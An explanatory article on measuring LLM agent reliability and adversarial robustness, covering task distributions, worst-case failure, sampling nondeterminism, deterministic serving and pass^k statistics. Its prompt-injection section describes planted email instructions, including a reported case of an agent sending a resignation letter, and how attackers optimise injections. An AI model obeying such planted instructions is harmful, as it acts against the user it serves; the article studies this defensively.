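# Reliability Statistics and Adversarial Robustness in Deployed LLM Agents

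## What do "reliable" and "robust" mean for an AI agent?

An LLM agent is a large language model plus the software and tools it uses to act, such as a browser, a mailbox or a code shell. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a loop in which the software prompts the model, acts on the output (typically by calling a function with the inputs the model chose), and puts the result into the next prompt.

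A deployed agent's reliability is how consistently and predictably it performs on inputs drawn from ordinary use. Its adversarial robustness is how well it performs when an opponent chooses the input to make it fail. Because reliability is an average and adversarial robustness is a worst case, an agent can score very well on one and very badly on the other.

### An assistant that reads email and pays bills

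Suppose a shop owner gives an assistant access to a mailbox and a bank account and asks it to pay the invoices that came in this week. The assistant searches the mailbox, opens four emails, checks the account numbers against a list of suppliers, sends four payments and reports back. That attempt, from the instruction to the final report, is one run. Its steps, tool calls and observations make up its trajectory. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) write a trajectory as three sequences: the actions the model takes, the states it observes in its environment, and its exchanges with the user. A second run of the same request can follow a different trajectory and still pay the right invoices.

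The trajectory matters for grading too. An assistant that pays all four suppliers but also forwards the mailbox to a stranger has failed, even if its final report is correct. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that an assessor of any agent has to look at intermediate actions and side effects as well as the last message.

Products similar to this example already exist. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that work through whatever apps the user connects. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes one that noticed a tester had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after the tester agreed. Dots can also buy things through a payment service, ChatGPT Wallet, and OpenAI offers them to every ChatGPT Plus subscriber, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*.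 The Geek's Russian-language report *OpenAI запустила кошелёк для покупок с ИИ-агентами* explains that a person must approve each wallet purchase, for instance with a fingerprint. Approval is a safeguard, meaning a protection outside the model. The shop owner's assistant has no approval step, which makes the agent's own behaviour easier to see.

### Reliability as an average

The assistant does not meet all emails equally often. Most are supplier invoices and newsletters, a few are complaints, and once in a while somebody sends a photographed bill in another language. This mix of tasks and inputs, each with its probability of occurring, is the task distribution. The average failure rate follows from it:

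**average failure rate = E[f(x)] = Σ D(x) · f(x)**

Here x is one complete input, meaning the owner's request plus everything the assistant reads while carrying it out. D is the task distribution, and D(x) is the probability that x comes up. f(x) is the probability that a run on x fails. E is the expectation, or average, over random draws of x from D, and Σ sums over all possible inputs. One minus the expected failure probability is the success rate, also written pass@1.

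The formula has a long history in software engineering, where D is called the "operational profile". It makes the success rate depend on both the agent and the task distribution. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. The first task comes up three times out of four, so the success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. If the two frequencies are swapped, the same agent succeeds 65% of the time. For this reason, Zhao treats reliability as specific to a user, because two shops could install the same assistant and see quite different success rates.

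A success rate is only the simplest summary of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds measures of whether repeated runs agree, whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do. The paper covers only "natural variation and incidental faults", not attacks. It excludes its safety score from the overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well on average.

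Averages give little weight to rare faults, which is usually right for ordinary use. Zhao cites a 1984 study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. An engineer working on reliability should therefore fix the five-year fault first. But this calculation assumes that faults are triggered by chance, and someone who knows how to trigger a 5,000-year fault can do so at any time.

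### What the attacker can do

Attackers usually target an agent like the shop owner's with prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them. This works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. NIST compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. NIST also uses "prompt injection" for attacks by the agent's own user. When a third party plants the text, NIST calls it "indirect prompt injection", and the user is often the victim.

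The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes an attack that OpenAI found in its own testing. An attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to set up an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, takes the instructions as genuine, and sends the resignation. After a security update, the agent caught this attempt and asked the user what to do.

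Measuring how well an agent resists such attacks requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, controls and wants, and how many attempts the attacker gets. Published threat models for email agents differ a good deal. In *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026), the attacker can write and send emails but has no access to the model's weights or the application's internals. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) considers agents with email, file and banking tools. Its attacker also works only through planted content, but knows the prompt templates and the format of every tool call. The paper bases this assumption on Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows its design. In the white-box version, the attacker also has the model's weights.

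What counts as a failure depends on the attacker's goal. NIST's categories of goals include disrupting the service, making the system act against its purpose, and extracting private information. For the shop owner, the most worrying failure is a payment to the wrong account.

### Robustness as a maximum

Once the threat model is fixed, the worst case has a formula of its own:

**worst-case failure rate = max f(x), over all x in A**

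A is the set of inputs that the stated attacker can produce, and f(x) is again the probability that a run on x fails, where failure now means the outcome the attacker wants. Robustness is one minus the maximum of f(x) over A, which is the failure probability for the most damaging input. The formula no longer includes the task distribution D because how rarely an input occurs on its own doesn't matter to the attacker.

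The average and worst-case failure rates can be very different. Suppose 10,000 different emails could reach the assistant, all equally likely, and the assistant always treats a given email the same way. It handles 9,999 of them correctly, but an odd phrase in the payment details of the other one makes it send money to the wrong account. The average failure rate is 1/10,000. If the attacker can send that one email, the worst-case failure rate is 1 and the assistant has no robustness.

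A higher success rate doesn't necessarily improve the worst case. If the assistant had started with a hundred such emails, its success rate would have been 99%. A developer who fixed ninety-nine of them would have raised the rate to 99.99% but left the worst case unchanged. Conversely, an assistant that refuses to pay anybody is perfectly robust against wrong payments but useless to the shop.

The result depends on A as much as on the agent. If the dangerous email only works when it comes from the bank's own address, and the attacker cannot forge that address, then the email is outside A and the worst-case failure rate is 0. A claim that an agent is robust is therefore incomplete without a threat model.

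In practice the attacker controls only part of x. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) splits the input into a trusted part, which holds the user's request and the system's instructions, and an untrusted part, such as the emails. The attacker may insert text at one designated place in the untrusted part but may not change the original content. A can be the set of variants this allows. The user's request still comes from ordinary use, so the measure again includes an average over requests, and it matters whether the attacker knows the request before writing the email.

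Suppose the owner makes two requests equally often, and each request has its own dangerous email that works only for that request. An attacker who sees the request first can pick the matching email and always succeed. An attacker who must write a single email in advance succeeds half the time. The first attacker's success rate is found by taking the maximum over emails for each request and then averaging over requests, which is how *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) writes adversarial risk for classifiers. The second attacker's is found by averaging over requests for each email and then taking the maximum over emails. The second calculation is probably closer to real prompt injection, because the attackers in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* optimise one injection over a set of representative tasks and hope it transfers to unseen tasks.

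### Rewording, tool faults and changed formats

Much of what disrupts an agent involves no attacker. The owner might write "settle this week's bills" instead of the usual phrase, or the bank's interface might time out or change its date format. Rabanser and colleagues test all three kinds of disturbance. They give the agent five rewordings of each task, make its tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and rename or reformat the data the tools return. The score for each kind is the success rate with the disturbance divided by the success rate without it, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% would score 0.9.

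Robustness to natural variation lies between average-case and worst-case performance. As in an attack, the input differs from the clean version in the test set, but nobody chose the difference for its effect on this particular agent. A bank's server, for example, times out about as often whichever model is calling it. Natural variation therefore has frequencies and can be included in an average, which is why it counts under reliability. Zhao treats it as a second layer of the same calculation, drawing a task from the distribution, then drawing one of the ways real users would phrase or format that task, and averaging over both.

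Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made the same distinction for image classifiers. They defined robustness to corruptions such as snow, blur and compression artefacts as expected accuracy, with each corruption weighted by its approximate real-world frequency. They contrasted this with accuracy under the worst small change tailored to the classifier.

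A test of rewordings can still produce a figure closer to the maximum effect than to the typical one. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Reliability depends on how often the bad formats come up, which this gap between a good format and a bad one does not measure.

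The literature uses "reliable" and "robust" inconsistently. NIST contrasts accuracy, meaning average-case performance, with robustness, meaning worst-case performance. The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) treats robustness as part of reliability and describes it in terms of worst-case scenarios, though its examples are failing tools and web pages that change mid-task. Maloyan's thesis on attacks, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), defines one of its robustness measures as the expected probability that a decision survives a small change to the input, which is an average. The meaning of a published robustness score therefore depends on whether the testers averaged over changes or searched for the worst one.

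### At least one failure in many tries

A low failure rate per run can still add up. If a single try fails with probability p, it succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

**probability of at least one failure in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

If the toy assistant, with p = 0.0001, works in a shop that receives 200 emails a day, it reads 10,000 emails in fifty days. The probability that it makes at least one wrong payment in that time, with no attacker involved, is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Milletarì and Kundu use the same arithmetic to calculate the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.

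The formula assumes independent tries with the same p, which may not hold in real use. If the same harmless newsletter arrives every morning, the toy assistant runs no new risk by reading it again. An attacker who knows the dangerous email raises the risk by sending it once, because p for that try is 1.

Unlike the agent in the toy case, real agents may treat the same email differently from one run to the next. If a planted email works 1% of the time, an attacker who sends it a hundred times has a 63% chance of causing at least one wrong payment, assuming the tries are independent.

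## Why does an agent give different outputs on identical inputs?

An agent can read the same invoice twice and do different things with it. One reason is that the software around a language model deliberately picks its words partly at random. Rounding errors in the model's arithmetic can also change the output, even when the operator turns this randomness off. Agents also work with websites and tools that change between runs, and a small difference early in a run can alter everything after it.

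### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the standard formula:

**probability of token i = e^(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ / T)**

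Here yᵢ is the score of token i, also called its logit, and the sum runs over all tokens j. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Suppose the assistant has just opened an invoice and only two next tokens are possible, "pay" with a score of 2 and "check" with a score of 1. At T = 1, the probability of "pay" is 73%. It rises to 88% at T = 0.5 and falls to 62% at T = 2. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token every time instead.

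Sampling makes two long outputs unlikely to match. Even if the most likely token had a 99% probability at every step, the model would select it at every step of a 200-token reply only about 13% of the time (0.99^200).

People who run a model on their own servers can make the draws repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. Users of commercial models have less control. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models return an error if a developer sets a non-default temperature, and Anthropic also tells developers to omit the setting for Claude Fable 5.2. The guide adds that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models.

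### Variation at temperature zero

In 2024, Atil and colleagues measured how much models' outputs vary on identical inputs. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and ran each set ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On some sets, the accuracy of the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points. When GPT-4o answered college mathematics questions after seeing a few worked examples, it chose the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and it did not write identical text in all ten runs for any question.

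Later papers often quote another figure from this study, a gap of up to 70 points between best and worst performance. The best score counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst score counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong, so the gap is not between two actual runs.

Atil and colleagues could not inspect the commercial services, so they could only guess why outputs varied. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own graphics processors (GPUs) without the usual speed optimisations, its output was the same every time. This suggested that the variation came from the way companies serve a model to many users at once.

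### Rounding errors and server load

Computers usually store the numbers in a model in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The computer has to round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, demonstrates this with the numbers 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰:

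**(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0**

**0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1**

In the first line, the computer has too few digits to store 10²⁰ and 0.1 together, so the 0.1 disappears. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added. The numbers inside a language model are usually much closer in size, and adding them in a different order tends to change only the last digits. But the model adds thousands of products to compute a single value, and it computes many such values for each token.

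The operations a model uses to generate text normally add numbers in a fixed order, as long as the size of the job stays the same. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. It found that changes in the order between identical requests mostly don't come from the GPU's many cores working in parallel and finishing unpredictably, which had been a common explanation.

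To save time, a busy server processes the requests in progress together as a batch, and the number of requests in the batch keeps changing. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with a two-core chip that must add a, b, c and d for one user's request. If that request is alone in the batch, the chip splits the sum to keep both cores busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch holds four requests, each core has whole requests to work on, and the chip computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two totals can differ in their last digits.

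The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the shop owner cannot see or control. Other users' text does not leak into the assistant's answer. The server would give identical results if exactly the same set of requests arrived again, but that rarely happens on a public service.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different 1,000-token answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

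All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended partway through a sentence about Feynman's birth. At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight answers can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so most of the variation must have arisen after token 103.

A tiny rounding error can change which word the model picks when two candidates are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several GPUs, batch sizes and models. The numerical noise was significant for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. Near-ties are uncommon, but a long text is more likely to contain one.

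*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of 350 requests processed one at a time with the outputs of the same requests on a server handling about six requests a second. In most cases, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. Most pairs of texts then diverged almost immediately.

Thinking Machines Lab addressed this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU. Its batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, a server took 26 seconds to complete 1,000 requests with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software took, though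 the lab had made little effort to optimise it.

### Deterministic serving in 2026

Developers of open-source serving software took up the idea quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for the SGLang serving engine less than two weeks later. The rival engine vLLM also has a deterministic mode, which its documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labelled as beta in November 2026.

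The main obstacle to deterministic inference is still its slower speed. Gond and colleagues measured an SGLang server that generated 931 tokens a second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415 tokens a second. They suspect this is why operators mostly keep deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

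Two newer designs avoid part of the slowdown. LLM-42 generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. Only requests that need determinism go through this check. CoRun pads each batch to a fixed size with dummy entries during generation, so the order of additions stays the same. In one test with 32 requests, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun.

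Besides batch size, a server may vary whether it processes a long prompt in one piece or in several, and whether it reuses stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. Both matter for agents, whose prompts grow at every step and mostly repeat what came before. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang gave exactly the same token scores under all these conditions. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM passed every comparison, and SGLang did so in one of two configurations. With Gemma 3 4B, both engines produced mismatches in every category of test.

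These mismatches are less serious than they sound, because Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of validated models and a small change in the scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged. Still, an operator cannot assume that a switch labelled "deterministic" covers every model. Qin and colleagues built their own engine, Vosti, and proved under stated assumptions that its output does not depend on how the server schedules the work. Its output matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. However, Vosti is slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang, and it runs on only one GPU.

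*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference, and there is some evidence that setting the temperature to zero can hurt performance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that a coding agent using DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature zero. Another agent, using Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0.2 and at zero. These results concern temperature zero, which is a different setting from determinism. vLLM's example of its deterministic mode uses a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed, so the model still samples less likely words but samples the same ones each time.

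### Changing pages, tool replies and models

Even with a deterministic model, an assistant can give different outputs when its owner types the same request on Monday and Tuesday, because the complete input x includes everything the assistant reads. A new email, a changed price on a supplier's website or a different date at the top of the prompt changes x.

Bjarnason and colleagues mention tool execution and timing as sources of variation outside the model. The bank's interface might time out on one run and work on the next. A server delay of a few seconds can also change which invoices the assistant finds, because a mailbox search misses any invoice that arrives after it runs.

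The model can also change. A provider may update it without changing its name, and the developer may notice only when results get worse. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites an early case in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Some providers now offer model names that always refer to the same version, such as Anthropic's name for Claude Opus 5, so developers can decide when to upgrade.

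Upgrading the model can change an agent's behavior even when its instructions stay the same. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 tends to use tools less often than Opus 4.6, while Opus 5 delegates work to subagents more readily than earlier models. Developers therefore have to retest an agent after each upgrade.

### How one token changes the rest of a run

Each token a model writes becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next one. In an agent, that text also includes tool calls and their results. A different word can lead to a different search, which returns a different page that goes into the next prompt.

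Bjarnason and colleagues studied how repeated runs diverge, using 60,000 trajectories from coding agents that attempted each task many times. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in one set-up, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero moved the median position of the first difference from token 5 to token 56, but did not prevent the runs from diverging.

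In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical in both runs. Then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, on the assumption that it was the right one, while the second searched a whole directory. Both reached the correct file, but the first run inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program, while the second solved the problem.

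A single pair of runs cannot prove that the opening phrase caused the failure, because further rounding differences could have occurred later. It does show that a choice between two phrases with nearly the same meaning can precede a real difference in action.

Outputs can differ between runs while the success rate stays about the same. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* ran GPT-5 three times to write test cases for 43 software requirements. Close to 96% of the test cases were valid each time, even though the cases could differ between runs. The task involved no chain of actions, so an early difference had less opportunity to grow.

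### Steady tools, unsteady arguments

Differences in an agent's actions matter more to its operator than differences in its wording. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studied differences in actions across 19 office tasks, such as looking up a colleague's address and sending a message about a moved meeting. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta attempted each task ten times at temperature 1, which gave 1,140 traces, or records of tool calls. The simulated tools always returned the same reply to the same call, so all the variation began with the models.

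The study gives each pair of runs two scores between 0 and 1. Tool sequence similarity measures how closely the runs match in the tools they called and the order they called them. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tools into the other, divides by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1. If one run looks up a contact and sends an email while another only sends the email, the score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

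Argument consistency measures how closely the values an agent passes to a tool, such as a recipient or a date, match between two calls. At each step, it is the number of values the calls share divided by the number of distinct values across both. Two emails with the same recipient and subject but different message texts share two of four distinct values, so their score is 0.5.

The models were fairly consistent in the sequence of tools they called, averaging 0.87, and less consistent in the arguments they passed, averaging 0.69. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, though, because a step where two runs call different tools also scores zero for arguments.

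Yagubyan then checked which kind of variation was associated with failure. Agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly when tool sequence similarity was at least 0.90, and 61.2% when it was lower. Argument consistency was not significantly related to success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless. That is plausible for these tasks, since searching for "alice" instead of "Alice" finds the same person. But none of the 19 tasks involved a payment. If the shop owner's assistant changed one digit in an account number, it would send the money to somebody else while using the same sequence of tools.

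The wording of the request had a large effect. Vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" had an argument consistency of 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clearer ones. When runs differed in tool use, the first difference appeared in the first two steps 60% of the time, which is less surprising given that most runs had only a few steps. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be steadier. The tools were simulated, and real tools do not always return the same reply, so agents may be less consistent in use than these results suggest. The effect of this variation on pass^k, the chance of succeeding several times in a row, has to be calculated separately.

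### What determinism is good for

If a deterministic assistant pays the wrong account, an investigator can reproduce the mistake by replaying the run, then delete one sentence from an email and see whether the payment changes. With an ordinary agent, the investigator couldn't tell from a single replay whether a change was due to the deletion or to chance. Gond and colleagues list evaluation, auditing and the automatic testing of new software versions among the tasks that need determinism, and vLLM recommends its deterministic mode for debugging.

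To replay a run in full, the operator needs a deterministic model and a record of the exact prompts, the seed and every tool reply, since the bank's website will not look the same a month later. The model must also run on the same kind of hardware with the same software. Qin and colleagues' proof, for example, does not cover a change of chip or compiler.

Many systems can work without deterministic model outputs. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) distinguishes variation in a model's output from variation in the process around it, and argues that not every model call has to be deterministic. For example, a payment assistant can word its reasoning differently on each run without paying an unlisted account if ordinary software checks each account number against the list of suppliers and blocks any payment that does not match.

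Determinism also does not make an agent correct. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of an engine that returns zeros for every request, which is deterministic but useless. If the whole agent is deterministic, including its tools, the failure probability f(x) for each complete input is either 0 or 1, so repeating a test on the same input provides no new information.

Fixing the random draws does not remove a model's sensitivity to formatting, so an agent that handles one input correctly may still fail on a nearly identical one. For example, a deterministic assistant could pay an invoice correctly on every run, but pay the wrong amount on every run if the supplier adds a comma.

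Attackers can exploit a deterministic agent, because an email that has worked once will work again whenever the rest of the input is the same. An attacker with a copy of the agent could test thousands of versions of an email in private and send the owner only one that worked. The attack might still fail, because the owner's mailbox contains other messages, which change the input. The more closely the attacker can reproduce the owner's prompts and mailbox, the more likely the email is to work on the first try.

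## How consistent are agents from run to run?

Agents often solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 long professional tasks. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 all five times. A success rate averages over both runs and tasks, so it cannot show whether an agent keeps failing the same tasks or fails different ones each time.

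### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Let s be the probability that one run of a particular task succeeds. If the runs are independent, then for that task:

**pass@1 = s**

**pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k**

**pass^k = s^k**

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. A benchmark's score on either metric is the average over its tasks.

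A programmer who can check every attempt with automatic tests needs only one good attempt, so pass@k is the useful number. For the shop owner, pass^k is the better guide, because the assistant pays bills every week with nobody watching, and a wrong payment costs money no matter how many correct ones came before it.

Suppose agent A always solves 80 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 20, while agent B solves every task 80% of the time.

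| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

Agent B's pass^5 is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Agent A's score is the same whether it is allowed retries or must succeed on every run. Its owner could learn which 20 tasks to do by hand, but agent B's owner couldn't, because agent B has no fixed set of tasks that it fails.

The overall success rate is not enough to calculate pass^k. Raising agent A's 80% to the fifth power would also give 33%, which is wrong by 47 points. Testers have to run each task several times, calculate the measure for each task, and only then take the average. If c of n runs of a task succeeded, the standard estimates, as Milletarì and Kundu give them, are:

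**estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

**estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)**

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the second formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If four out of five runs succeeded, six of the ten possible pairs contain no failure, and the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%. Milletarì and Kundu show that squaring gives too high an estimate on average, because it can count the same successful run twice.

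Neither estimate is very precise when n is small. Five successes in five runs give an estimated pass^5 of 100%, but an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five runs.

### Gaps in recent tests

Real agents fall between A and B. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one set-up, Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. With the same pass@1, an agent like A would have a pass^5 of 63.5% and an agent like B only about 10%, so most of Devstral-2's failures were on tasks that it failed repeatedly. The weaker DeepSWE-preview was less consistent. In another set-up, its pass^5 of 15.5% was less than half its pass@1 of 34.4%.

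Both of those models are now old, and the best current ones are much steadier on some kinds of work. In one test from *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark of questions about changes in land seen from satellites, each model answered 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, once or twice on 13, and never on 20. The much weaker GPT-6 Luna was right all three times on only 42 questions and once or twice on 100.

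Models with similar single-run scores can differ in consistency. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems of one set in all three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them every time. The uncertainty ranges of their first-run scores overlapped, so the first run alone was not enough to clearly distinguish the models.

Models can also be inconsistent on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

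These were single questions with no tools, so the result is not direct evidence about agents. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so a random sample of easy questions would probably produce a smaller drop. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

Inconsistency is still common among strong models acting as agents over many steps. Besides the professional tasks, which come from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Sediqin and colleagues analysed five public runs per model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks. They counted each model's earliest run as its official result. Across five models, the official runs had 180 passes, but in 68 of those cases the model failed the same task in at least one of its other four runs. This happened for 21 of Claude Fable 5.1's 43 official passes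 and 13 of Claude Opus 5.5's 47.

An official pass also tends to overstate an agent's typical performance. On Agents' Last Exam, which gives partial credit, Sediqin and colleagues looked at tasks that had an official pass but varied between runs. For all five models, the average score over the repeats was 0.12 to 0.31 lower than the official score. Chance would produce such a drop, because some passes are lucky and choosing only the tasks that passed also selects the lucky runs.

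### How much of a score is chance?

A benchmark score would change if the testers ran the agent again or picked different tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate these two effects. Suppose the testers draw M tasks at random from all the tasks the agent might be given and run each one N times.

When the tasks are fixed, the variance comes from the runs. Each run either succeeds or fails, so if its probability of success is s, its outcome has a variance of s(1 − s). Averaging N independent runs of each task divides this variance by N, and averaging over M tasks divides it by M again.

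Now suppose the testers somehow knew s exactly for every task they drew. Their average would still depend on which M tasks came up. If τ² is the variance of s across all possible tasks, this adds τ²/M. By the law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, the two parts simply add:

**variance of the score = τ² / M + E[s(1 − s)] / (N · M)**

The first term is the between-task part and the second is the within-task part. N appears only in the second term, so extra runs reduce only the within-task part, while extra tasks reduce both.

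Agents A and B are the two extremes. For agent A, every s is either 0 or 1, so the within-task variance is zero and τ² is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For agent B, every s is 0.8, so τ² is zero and the within-task variance is 0.16. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of the work each agent might do, both scores have a standard error of 4 percentage points with one run per task (the square root of 0.16/100). With ten runs per task, agent B's standard error falls to 1.3 points, while agent A's stays at 4.

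For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 87 professional tasks, Sediqin and colleagues found a between-task variance of 0.143 and a within-task variance of 0.040. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a standard error of about 4.6 points with one run per task and 4.2 points with five. Running twice as many tasks once each would reduce it to 3.2 points, with 174 runs instead of 435. Repeated runs are still necessary for measuring consistency, but adding tasks makes the average more precise with fewer runs.

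Testers who treat repeated runs of the same task as new tasks will think their score is far more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points.

All of this assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the agent's real work. Suppose one in ten bills that reach the shop owner is a photograph, which the assistant always misreads, and the test set contains only typed invoices. The assistant could score 100% in the test and 90% in the shop. Running each typed invoice a thousand times or adding more of them would not reveal the problem. The variance formula describes how far a score may scatter around its average on the test set, which in this case is higher than the average in the shop.

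### Small differences between agents

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the difference between their success rates can be measured more precisely than either rate, because a hard task tends to lower both scores and so has less effect on the difference. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen-3.8-27b on 104 banking tasks before and after further training. Its success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. Each rate had a standard error of at least 3 percentage points, but the standard error of the difference was 1.2 points.

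The same comparison shows why it helps to report more than one measure. Averaged over five areas of business, the trained model was clearly better at pass@1. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. Training probably made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

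Noise from run to run remains even when the tasks are the same. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Their typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. They also calculated how many full benchmark runs each agent needs before a real improvement is likely to show up. Their figures match the usual formula:

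**runs per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²**

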